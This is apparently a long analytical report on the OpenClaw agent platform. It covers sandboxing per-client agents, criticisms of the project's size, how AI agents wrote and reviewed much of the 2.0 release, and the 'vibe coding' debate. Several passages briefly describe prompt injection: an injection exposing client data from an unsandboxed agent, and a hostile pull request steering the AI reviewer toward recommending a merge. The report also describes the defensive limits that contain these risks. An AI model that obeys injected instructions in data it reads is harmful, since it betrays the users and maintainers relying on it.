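The sixth cell, which is easy to overlook, is for the agent that the agency's own staff use. No agent should run directly on the host, because Fleet keeps the clients' data in folders there, and one prompt injection against an unsandboxed agent could expose all five clients' data.

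Each client also needs its own Slack or Telegram bot, model key and spending limit. The agency shouldn't put a GitHub token that works for every client into any of the cells. It should be equally careful with each cell's own token, because if it gives Acme the token for Acme's cell, Acme can probably access whatever the agency has stored there.

A firewall should limit each cell to the services it needs. The agency can update its own cell first, use it for a few days, and then move the clients' cells to the same version. It should name that version with `--image`, because the default is the newest image at the time.

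Several risks remain. All five agents run on one server, so they all stop if it fails. Containers can't prevent an agency employee from pasting one client's plans into another client's chat. Fleet's commands may change without notice, which could break the agency's scripts. When a client leaves, `openclaw fleet rm acme --purge-data --force` permanently deletes its data from the host, but the agency still has to delete the backups and ask the model provider about any copies it holds.

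The agency should start with its own cell and one client who knows that the system is experimental. If a client's contract forbids storing its data on the same machine as another client's, that client needs a separate server from the start. An agency that can't look after six Gateways would do better to wait for OpenClaw Enterprise to mature or to pay another company to host the agents.

### The case against adoption

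Some critics think OpenClaw is too large to trust. ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026) reports that Cohen counted nearly 400,000 lines of code in early 2026, most of it written by AI, and that a later post put the figure above 430,000. No company is likely to review that much code, especially when it changes every day. The OpenClaw project replies that its core is small and that companies can remove the plugins they don't use. This reduces the code that runs, but the remaining plugins run inside the Gateway without a sandbox, so a flaw in one can affect everything the Gateway holds. A company that can't accept this risk would be better off with a smaller program.

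According to the same post, agents running in the background call models constantly, often for tasks that a simple script could do. This is a fair criticism of how many people use OpenClaw. UNU avoids the problem by forwarding emails with a small cloud function and using the agent only when someone wants to change the forwarding rules or a task needs judgement. A company should handle routine work the same way, and run a month-long pilot with a spending limit before estimating the annual cost. If most of the bill comes from the agent checking whether anything has happened, a script can do that instead.

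Frequent changes are a harder problem, because even on the extended-stable channel a company has to move to a new release line about once a month. UNU says its design reduces an OpenClaw update to changing one version number. That claim predates the move to SQLite, and updates like that one need a backup and a test in each workspace. A company that reviews new software only once a year isn't ready to run OpenClaw.

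Many employers have banned OpenClaw. In February, security fears led Meta and other AI companies to restrict its use, according to the headline of a story linked from Slashdot's *OpenClaw 2.0 Is Here, Ushering In the Era of 'Multiplayer' AI Coding* (2026). *OpenClaw z novo poslovno različico rešuje ugled izvirnega izdelka* (2026), in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, attributes the bans to weak default settings and to analysts who called the project an unacceptable security risk. The foundation acknowledges that bans are common. Lin writes that most organisations' IT departments ban platforms like OpenClaw by default, and gives this as the reason for building OpenClaw Enterprise.

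A company that likes OpenClaw can still reasonably ban private installations, because an employee can install it with its default settings on a work laptop without the company knowing. The company can instead run a pilot on a server that its own IT staff control. Forrester's *Agentic AI Enters Its Enterprise Execution Era* similarly describes OpenClaw as close to being relevant for enterprises but not a ready-made solution, and most useful for learning how such systems behave. For the pilot, the company should pick a job that it can easily do by hand, and give the agent only data that would do little harm if leaked.

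## How the release was built and what its contributor figures show

OpenClaw 2.0 will worry companies that hesitate over the project's size and pace. According to Rudolph, the release contains roughly half of all the pull requests OpenClaw had ever merged. The foundation's ten full-time staff could hardly have written and checked so much by hand. Agents did much of both, so the project's figures are a poor guide to how many people worked on the release or how carefully anyone read the code.

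### What each figure counts

Rudolph gives the numbers of contributors and pull requests, and OpenClaw gives the number of changes in the release notes.

| Figure | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 933 contributors | Everyone the project credits with work on the release | |
| 569 first-time contributors | Those who had never contributed before | 61% of contributors |
| More than 16,000 pull requests | Sets of changes that maintainers merged | About half of all merged so far |
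| 17,675 changes | Pull requests and direct commits that OpenClaw analysed for the notes | |
| 6,364 maintainer changes | Changes that mainly affect the people who build OpenClaw | 36% of the 17,675 changes |

A direct commit is a change a developer adds without opening a pull request. Judging by the difference between the two totals, 2.0 probably contained up to about 1,700 of them.

OpenClaw's release tools search the code's history and list every pull request merged between one version and the next. OpenClaw's *2026.6.9 beta.1* lists 375 for an ordinary test version in June. Version 2.0 had more than 40 times as many, but a pull request can be very small. One in 2.0 that corrects the line wrapping of a security warning counts as much as one that rebuilds part of the session database.

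A contributor can also be an AI agent. In September, the project gave an agent called Kip the role of "Clawtributor" after merging its first pull request. *The Clawtributor* (Kip, 2026) describes the change, which stopped long names from running into the next column of the Control UI. Kip runs on OpenClaw, on Ben Welsh's Raspberry Pi. In the notes for version 2026.8.2, the project also thanks `cursoragent`, apparently the account of the coding agent Cursor. The project sometimes thanks people for reporting a problem that someone else fixed, and Rudolph doesn't say whether the 933 include them.

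Many newcomers are not programmers. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), Vincent Koc of the foundation says that a good proportion of merged first-time pull requests come from people who have a specific problem and use an agent to fix it. Maintainers often help finish the change. The 569 newcomers are therefore good evidence that contributing to OpenClaw is easy, but they only weakly suggest that hundreds more people now understand its code.

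Koc also describes people copying other contributors' pull requests to build a reputation. The project displayed badges for the number of merged pull requests, and maintainers treated the badges as a sign of trust.

### An average of 17 pull requests

The 16,000 pull requests came from 933 contributors, an average of about 17 each, but few contributors are likely to have had close to that number. If each of the 569 newcomers had one pull request merged, the other 364 contributors would have averaged 42. Even in that group, a few people would probably have had hundreds of pull requests and many would have had two or three.

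OpenClaw does not appear to have published a breakdown by contributor for 2.0, but the notes for the next release, 2026.8.2, give some idea of how the work was divided. Near the start of the detailed list, 35 entries about the Control UI name a contributor, and 23 of those name `steipete`, Steinberger's account. Of 32 such entries about installation and setup, only three name that account. Steinberger seems to have done most of the credited work on the Control UI and very little on installation and setup, although agents may have written many of the changes credited to that account.

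The average also depends on how long a release takes. It was about six for 2026.8.2 and four for 2026.9.1, which both came after much shorter gaps. Over seven weeks, a regular contributor can add pull requests every day, while someone who fixes one bug still counts once. The high average for 2.0 therefore doesn't mean its contributors were three or four times as productive as those who worked on the other two releases.

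### The pause between releases

Before 2.0, OpenClaw had 106 releases in the 230 days from its first commit in November 2025 to the July release. It then went 48 days without a new regular version.

Some releases still appeared during the pause. The first extended-stable version, 2026.6.33, gave Gateway operators fixes for the June release. Amplifying's *OpenClaw Foundation*, part of an index of AI agents, mentions a version 2026.7.2 in August, with snapshots of SQLite sessions and the option to rewind or fork a conversation. OpenClaw counts 2026.7.1 as the release before 2.0, so 2026.7.2 was probably a beta. If so, some users were trying parts of 2.0 weeks before everyone else.

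The developers also kept merging changes throughout. Under the July rules, OpenClaw prepares each release on a separate branch so that testing doesn't hold up new work. Anything merged into the main code after the July branch split off would have gone into 2.0. The July release's documentation was published in pull request #107040, and 2.0 includes pull requests numbered as low as #101748. The 16,000 merges therefore probably began a little before 13 July and took seven or eight weeks.

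That is about 300 a day. If the earlier half of the project's pull requests took 230 days, the developers previously merged about 70 a day. This supports Rudolph's statement that development sped up while releases stopped.

Waiting was reasonable while the storage, the browser app and the release process were all changing at once, but it made the release riskier. Users received all the changes on the same day, and if something broke, the developers had more than 17,000 changes to search for the cause, compared with a few hundred in a small update.

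### Building OpenClaw with OpenClaw

At first, contributors mostly used their own coding tools. In an early edition of its contribution rules, OpenClaw welcomed AI-written pull requests but asked people to mark them and say how much testing they had done. By spring, it also wanted contributors with access to Codex to run a Codex code review before opening a pull request.

The project had meanwhile begun running its own agents. In May, Reece (2026) quoted a post by Steinberger saying that about 100 Codex agents were constantly running in the cloud, reviewing every pull request and issue. If someone fixed a bug, an agent would eventually find the six-month-old report about it and close it with a reference to the fix. Steinberger was trying to find out how people would build software if the cost of running models didn't matter.

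These agents work through ClawSweeper, the project's review and maintenance bot. OpenClaw's *ClawSweeper Dashboard* (2026) shows 7,634 reviews across three of the project's repositories in the week to 1 May, or about one every 80 seconds. It also lists 2,538 candidates for further work, so the bot was finding possible jobs as well as checking finished ones.

While building 2.0, the team moved from separate agents to shared ones, using the new shared cloud sessions. By 12 August, the topics of a question session with Steinberger included using OpenClaw to build OpenClaw, team servers and collaboration between agents (OpenClaw, 2026).

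The agents do more than write and review code. The 2.0 notes mention "proof agents" that can control a desktop, presumably to demonstrate that a change works. Remote OpenClaw has a copy of the project's June instructions for preparing a release, written for an agent. They let the agent run the normal process from start to finish, but it needs a person's permission to change the version number or publish anything. It prepares only a beta unless someone specifies a stable release.

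"Building OpenClaw with OpenClaw" is only partly accurate. Much of the reviewing runs on Codex, and one maintainer, Val Alexander, told GitHub about using Copilot to review AI-written pull requests. The team also developed shared sessions during this release, so it can't have used them for all 16,000 pull requests. The team doesn't report how many it used them for.

Nobody can count the AI-written changes from their labels either, because just before the 2.0 release OpenClaw dropped its rule that contributors must disclose AI assistance. This fits Steinberger's view. He objects to the term "vibe coding" but told GitHub that nobody cares who wrote the code as long as the contributor has thought about the feature. Dropping the rule makes sense for reviewers, since a label that applies to nearly every pull request doesn't help them tell good ones from bad, but it makes the project harder to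 study from outside.

### Deciding what to merge

AI made it much easier to submit code to OpenClaw than to review it. *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw* (Bathija, 2026) reports that pull requests rose from two a week in December 2025 to 3,400 a week in February. The share that maintainers merged fell from about 48% to less than 9.3%. One person submitted 106 pull requests in a day, with a median gap of three seconds between them.

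Many contributors also duplicated each other's work. Six people independently fixed the same bug in Brave Search, and more than ten tried to add the same search provider. Bathija blames this on people using the same few coding agents. That may be part of the reason, but thousands of users running into the same bug would send duplicate fixes even without AI. Bathija works for Greptile, which sells AI code review and reviews OpenClaw's pull requests, so the company benefits if readers think projects need more automated review.

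The project uses two bots to manage its queue of pull requests. According to OpenClaw's *Pull request review flow*, Barnacle follows fixed rules and can label, comment on or close a pull request that has no useful evidence (such as test results or screenshots), mixes unrelated work or comes from someone with more than 20 open. It never runs the contributor's code. ClawSweeper uses AI to review the change and assess the evidence. A separate process closes unassigned pull requests after three weeks without activity.

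OpenClaw's limit of 20 open pull requests per contributor is generous compared with that of WooCommerce, an open-source shop system that faced a similar flood and allows outside contributors only three each. OpenClaw's limit stops someone from sending 106 in a day and leaving them all open, but a contributor whose changes are merged quickly can still add hundreds over a summer.

ClawSweeper's approval counts as supporting evidence, and maintainers make the final decision. They can also tell the bot to merge a pull request automatically once it meets certain conditions. According to a copy of ClawSweeper's instructions on skills.cat, permission to merge is off by default, the AI reviewers receive no credentials for changing the code, and fixed scripts do the merging with access that soon expires. A prompt injection in a hostile pull request might lead the reviewer to recommend the change,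 but the reviewer can't merge anything itself.

People can't have read all of this code closely. At ten minutes each, 16,000 pull requests would take about 2,700 hours to read, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work for ten people. The foundation has six engineers. Volunteers and maintainers from other companies help, but most of them have other jobs. Josh Lehman, a maintainer, told GitHub that it had become normal for maintainers to correct a pull request themselves instead of sending it back, which takes longer than reading it.

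The merge rate must also have risen far above 9% since February. Judging by GitHub's numbering, people opened only about 26,000 issues and pull requests combined between the July release and the last changes in 2.0, though some of the 16,000 merged pull requests were older. The most likely explanation is that maintainers and their agents opened most of the merged pull requests. In Bathija's data, people with more than five pull requests already had 18.6% merged, compared with 8.2% for first-timers.

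### Testing so many changes

When a merge lands every five minutes, slow tests soon delay everyone. OpenClaw lists 27 improvements under maintainer changes in 2.0, most of which speed up automated tests or release preparation. Tests for trusted contributors' pull requests now run on faster machines.

Two pull requests can each pass testing separately and still break something when combined. One fix in 2.0 repairs the code's formatting after this happened. Another restores the Control UI's sidebar after an accidental edit cut it short.

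Some of the tests were also unreliable. The fixes in 2.0 include several for checks that could pass or give a reassuring result without good reason:

- A check of the Gateway's protocol passed even when the published description no longer matched the code.
- One kind of quality test could count as evidence although nothing had run.
- A stress test for the Gateway did not measure how it handled truly simultaneous work.

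Finding these faults made later tests more trustworthy, but some earlier passes proved less than they seemed to. The protocol fix's number, #133090, suggests that it was opened only days before the release. Maintainers also have a documented way to bypass the automated checks, though the project records each use so that others can find out afterwards.

The developers now require human approval before anyone raises the version of a database schema, and discussion before other significant changes to SQLite. This is sensible because users can't easily reverse a database migration.

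A regular release normally goes to beta users first. Under the July rules, if they find a fault, maintainers publish another numbered beta instead of replacing the first. Under the more detailed autumn rules, OpenClaw now tests nine combinations of installation and upgrade across Linux, Windows and macOS, and a cancelled test run blocks the release just as a failed one does. Failing tests in the main code don't delay a release, because the developers test the release branch separately. The autumn rules postdate 2.0, so they don't prove that 2.0 went through the same checks.

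Security reports also burden maintainers, since automated tools can produce them much faster than people can investigate them. In *State of the Claw*, Steinberger argues that a severity score doesn't establish whether anyone can exploit a flaw. That also depends on who can reach the Gateway, what permissions they have and how the owner has configured it. Maintainers can dismiss many reports quickly by checking these conditions and applying OpenClaw's rule for closing reports that don't show a way to bypass a security boundary, but they still have to read each one carefully enough not to dismiss a real flaw.

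### What the next two releases fixed

Version 2026.8.2 came out within days of 2.0 with 784 pull requests, 10 direct commits and 134 contributors. Version 2026.9.1 followed with 1,186 pull requests, 28 direct commits and 281 contributors. OpenClaw doesn't state how many of these changes fixed problems in 2.0, but the early parts of both sets of release notes, which cover installation and the Control UI, give a sample.

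| | 2026.8.2 | 2026.9.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes in the sample | At least 42 | 84 |
| Improvements in the sample | 21 | 24 |
| Fixes for each improvement | At least 2.0 | 3.5 |

The 2026.8.2 sample also has nine entries for documentation or translation and four for security. If the rest of that release had the same mix, it would contain roughly 430 bug fixes and 220 improvements. Those early parts may not be typical, so both figures could be far off.

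Some of the fixes were for problems that existed before 2.0. The "More fixes" section of the shorter 2026.8.2 notes links to 58 problem reports. Of these, 42 have numbers above #133308, the highest among the maintainer changes listed individually for 2.0, so people probably opened them in the last days before the release or soon after it. The other 16 are older, one of them by months. If the same share, 42 of 58, applies to the estimated 430 fixes, about 310 of them repaired problems reported around the time of 2.0 or later. Some of these problems may have existed for months before anyone reported them, so 2.0 probably introduced fewer than 310.

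The developers also started some of the new work in 2026.8.2 before they finished 2.0, including the pull requests for background sessions and the new iPhone message controls. They were already building the next release while they tested 2.0, which helps explain how 784 pull requests could follow so quickly.

Fixes also far outnumbered improvements in 2026.9.1, so the number of fixes alone isn't evidence that 2.0 was unusually faulty. But the comparison is imperfect because 2026.9.1 still included repairs for damage from the August upgrade.

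Besides the failed session migrations, OpenClaw fixed conversations in which the agent stopped after using a tool or acknowledging the request, without giving a final answer. Someone who asked it to find the iPad receipt might have received a promise to look for it and nothing more. The linked report is numbered among those filed around the release or just after it, so the long pause and the automated tests either missed the problem or failed to stop it from shipping.

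## Steinberger's objection to the term "vibe coding"

Agents wrote and reviewed so much of OpenClaw 2.0 that many people would call it vibe-coded. Steinberger considers that term a slur because he thinks it makes difficult work sound easy. His critics are more worried about whether anyone has read the code.

### Two interviews in February 2026

Steinberger made the remark in at least two podcast interviews that month. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, he was talking about people who discover coding agents, get excited and build needlessly complicated systems around them. He said some of them "maybe start vibe coding", then added, "I actually think vibe coding is a slur."

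Fridman asked Steinberger whether he preferred the term "agentic engineering". Steinberger said yes, and that he tells people this is what he does. He added that after three in the morning he may switch to vibe coding, which he regrets the next day when he has to clean up. The interview was out by 19 February, when *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026) quoted from it.

The second interview was on OpenAI's podcast, just after Steinberger had accepted a job at the company. Business Insider's *OpenClaw creator says 'vibe coding' has become a slur* (2026) quotes him complaining that people who write software "the old way" dismiss the new way as vibe coding and "don't understand that it's a skill." Although OpenAI sells a coding agent and benefits if programmers take this kind of work seriously, Steinberger's new job doesn't explain his opinion, because he had already expressed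 it to Fridman while still weighing job offers.

In both interviews he compared coding with agents to learning an instrument, saying that someone who plays a piano once and hears a bad sound shouldn't blame the piano. He told Fridman that part of the skill is remembering that an agent starts each session without any information about the project, so the user has to point it to the relevant parts of the program.

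### What he says he does instead

Steinberger told Fridman that he runs between four and ten agents at once and dictates most of his instructions. When someone sends him a pull request, he first asks Codex whether it understands what the person was trying to achieve, then whether the pull request is the best way to do it. Usually it isn't, so he directs Codex to other parts of the program and discusses alternatives, including larger rewrites. He runs the tests on his own computer, and if they pass, he adds the change to the main code. When something turns out badly, he has an agent fix it instead of returning to the earlier version.

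He also decides what belongs in OpenClaw, what should be a plugin and what to refuse. He doubts that anyone can automate the whole process, because his idea of what to build changes as he tries things out.

At least in February, Steinberger was reading some of the code. He skipped what he called the boring parts, such as code that moves data from one form to another or positions a button, but said he had to read code that touched the database. He also looked at code in other people's pull requests because it could be malicious.

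### How the term widened

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined "vibe coding" in a post in February 2025. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, summarises its original meaning as prompting an AI, accepting everything it produces without reading the changes, and pasting any error messages back in. Osmani thinks the term suited quick prototyping. Karpathy used it enthusiastically to describe a new way to program, and it only later became an insult.

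The term soon spread to nearly any programming with AI, and Collins Dictionary made it the word of the year for 2025. Delve's *Agentic engineering solves the vibe coding problem in workplaces* associates it with people who could suddenly get an app running within days for $20 a month. IBM's *What is agentic engineering?* (Gutowska, 2026) defines vibe coding as prompting AI tools to generate code instead of writing it by hand. That definition would cover even a careful engineer who checks every line of the generated code.

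Willison (2025), in *Vibe engineering*, kept "vibe coding" for fast, irresponsible work and half-jokingly suggested "vibe engineering" for the work of professionals who remain accountable for their software. By February 2026, Willison thought "agentic engineering" was becoming the accepted term. Gutowska credits Karpathy with coining that term too, but Steinberger had already used it in the title of a 2025 blog post.

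### Which meaning he objects to

Steinberger mainly objects to the wider meaning. It annoys him to hear the term used for work that takes months of practice. His joke about three in the morning works only if vibe coding is a real and careless way to program, which is close to what Karpathy described. He also did not object when Fridman said that Steinberger had "vibe-coded" the conversion of an earlier project, VibeTunnel, to another programming language. An agent had worked on that alone for about six hours, and Steinberger then had to change one detail.

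He is right about that, because a term that covers both a beginner's weekend app and an experienced engineer's reviewed code is too broad to describe either well.

But Steinberger's argument about skill doesn't settle whether the term applies to him, because Karpathy was describing accepting code without reading it, which a very skilled person can also do. Steinberger's practice differs in most respects, since he questions the agent's plan, runs tests and reads the risky parts. Still, Karpathy's description fits fairly well for the boring parts, which Steinberger says make up most software.

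### The case for keeping the label

Some of the strongest criticism comes from Mario Zechner and Armin Ronacher, who made Pi, the agent program at the core of OpenClaw. Mims (2026) interviewed them for *The AI Superstars Who Say a ‘Vibe Slop’ Crisis Is Coming*. They use "vibe slop" for software whose makers prompted an AI instead of doing the hard work of design and testing. Both use AI for drudge work, but they complain that companies are accepting bugs, outages and security flaws later in return for speed now.

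Zechner doesn't single out Steinberger in the article, and Steinberger would say that he does design and test. But Zechner also argues that agents are better at writing new code than at improving existing code, so a project that grew quickly with AI runs into trouble once it is large. Gavriel Cohen, the founder of NanoClaw, makes a similar complaint about the size of OpenClaw's code.

Steinberger produced so much code that it is hard to believe he read most of it. Fridman credited him with 6,600 commits (recorded sets of changes) in January 2026, or one every four and a half minutes if he worked 16 hours a day all month.

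When the host of OpenAI's podcast asked whether he still ships code without reading it, Steinberger replied, "Most code is boring," and said he had a pretty good understanding of what the AI writes. He also compares himself to a manager. When he led a team of engineers, he had to accept that they would not write exactly the code he wanted.

The comparison with a manager reasonably describes his job, but an engineer whose manager doesn't read their code at least knows what it does and can answer questions about it a year later. If Steinberger doesn't read an agent's code, perhaps no person has. Other agents can review it, and Mims reports that many people at the leading AI labs consider this enough. Rohan Varma, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, told Mims that human engineers there are still responsible for reviewing AI-written code in critical systems.

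Steinberger's other defence is that imperfect code can be good enough for now. If it proves too slow or causes problems, he told Fridman, "we can always redo it." *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he called the outdated architecture OpenClaw's biggest problem and that the team spent two months rebuilding it for OpenClaw 2.0. Projects written by hand also need rebuilding, but this rebuild caused problems for users when the move to SQLite stopped some of their Gateways from starting.

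The new database is also the kind of code Steinberger said he has to read. He later called its synchronous design the biggest mistake of the move. Reading every line might not have revealed the problem, because each line can be correct while the overall design is too slow. Even if people read more code, as critics want, someone would still need to question the design.

### How much code other people review

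OpenClaw isn't unusual in leaving much of its code without close human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 open-source repositories from organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents as Steinberger does, the share fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents can't fully explain the low rate.

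*On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned none of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. Steinberger's stated habit of looking closely at strangers' code is therefore more cautious than many projects' practice.

Both studies measure whether somebody else reviewed a change, but they don't show whether its author read it first. Vibe coding, in Karpathy's sense, differs from other work with AI because the author doesn't read the code.

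### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI tools, and accounted for company-wide changes by also looking at colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

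Average pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute only part of this increase to AI, which in their main estimate multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers weren't simply cutting their work into smaller pieces.

The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work did not rise. Meanwhile, the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

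This is fairly good evidence against the prediction that software soon breaks down when people review less of it. It also somewhat supports Steinberger's comparison with learning an instrument. Developers' output was about 1.5 times its pre-AI level three months after they started using AI, and twice its pre-AI level after nine months. But the models also improved during those months, and the most productive developers may have used AI more.

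Managers gained the most, about 86% on average, compared with 27% to 42% for most engineers. This fits Steinberger's belief that leading a team prepared him to work with agents. A simpler explanation is that many managers had written little code before, so even a small increase looks large as a percentage.

The study can't show that unread code is safe. People still reviewed two-thirds of the pull requests, and He and colleagues had no record of whether developers read their own AI-written code before submitting it. The researchers also warn that reverts miss many defects and are a poor measure of how hard the code will be to maintain. Reverts would be an especially poor measure for Steinberger's projects, which could have many faults and hardly any reverts because he has an agent repair mistakes instead of reverting them.

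### More code but few extra releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared what the two did afterwards. The table shows the combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

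| What the developers produced | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Commits | 2.8 times (up 180%) |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times (up 50%) |
| Releases | 1.3 times (up 30%) |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the work people still have to do after an AI writes the code, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months after launch did not.

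The figures may support Steinberger's objection, since releases should have risen much more if making software with AI were as easy as he thinks the term implies. People still have to do the choosing, checking and finishing, which he counts as part of the skill. Critics can also read the figures as a sign that much of the extra code does little for users.

But the study counts all users of the same tool alike, whether they read the code carefully or accept everything. It also measures quality only indirectly, through app ratings and downloads, and leaves out software that companies make for their own use.

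Releases are an imperfect measure of finished work too, because they vary greatly in size. OpenClaw's developers published very few releases in the weeks before 2.0, although they were still working on the software.
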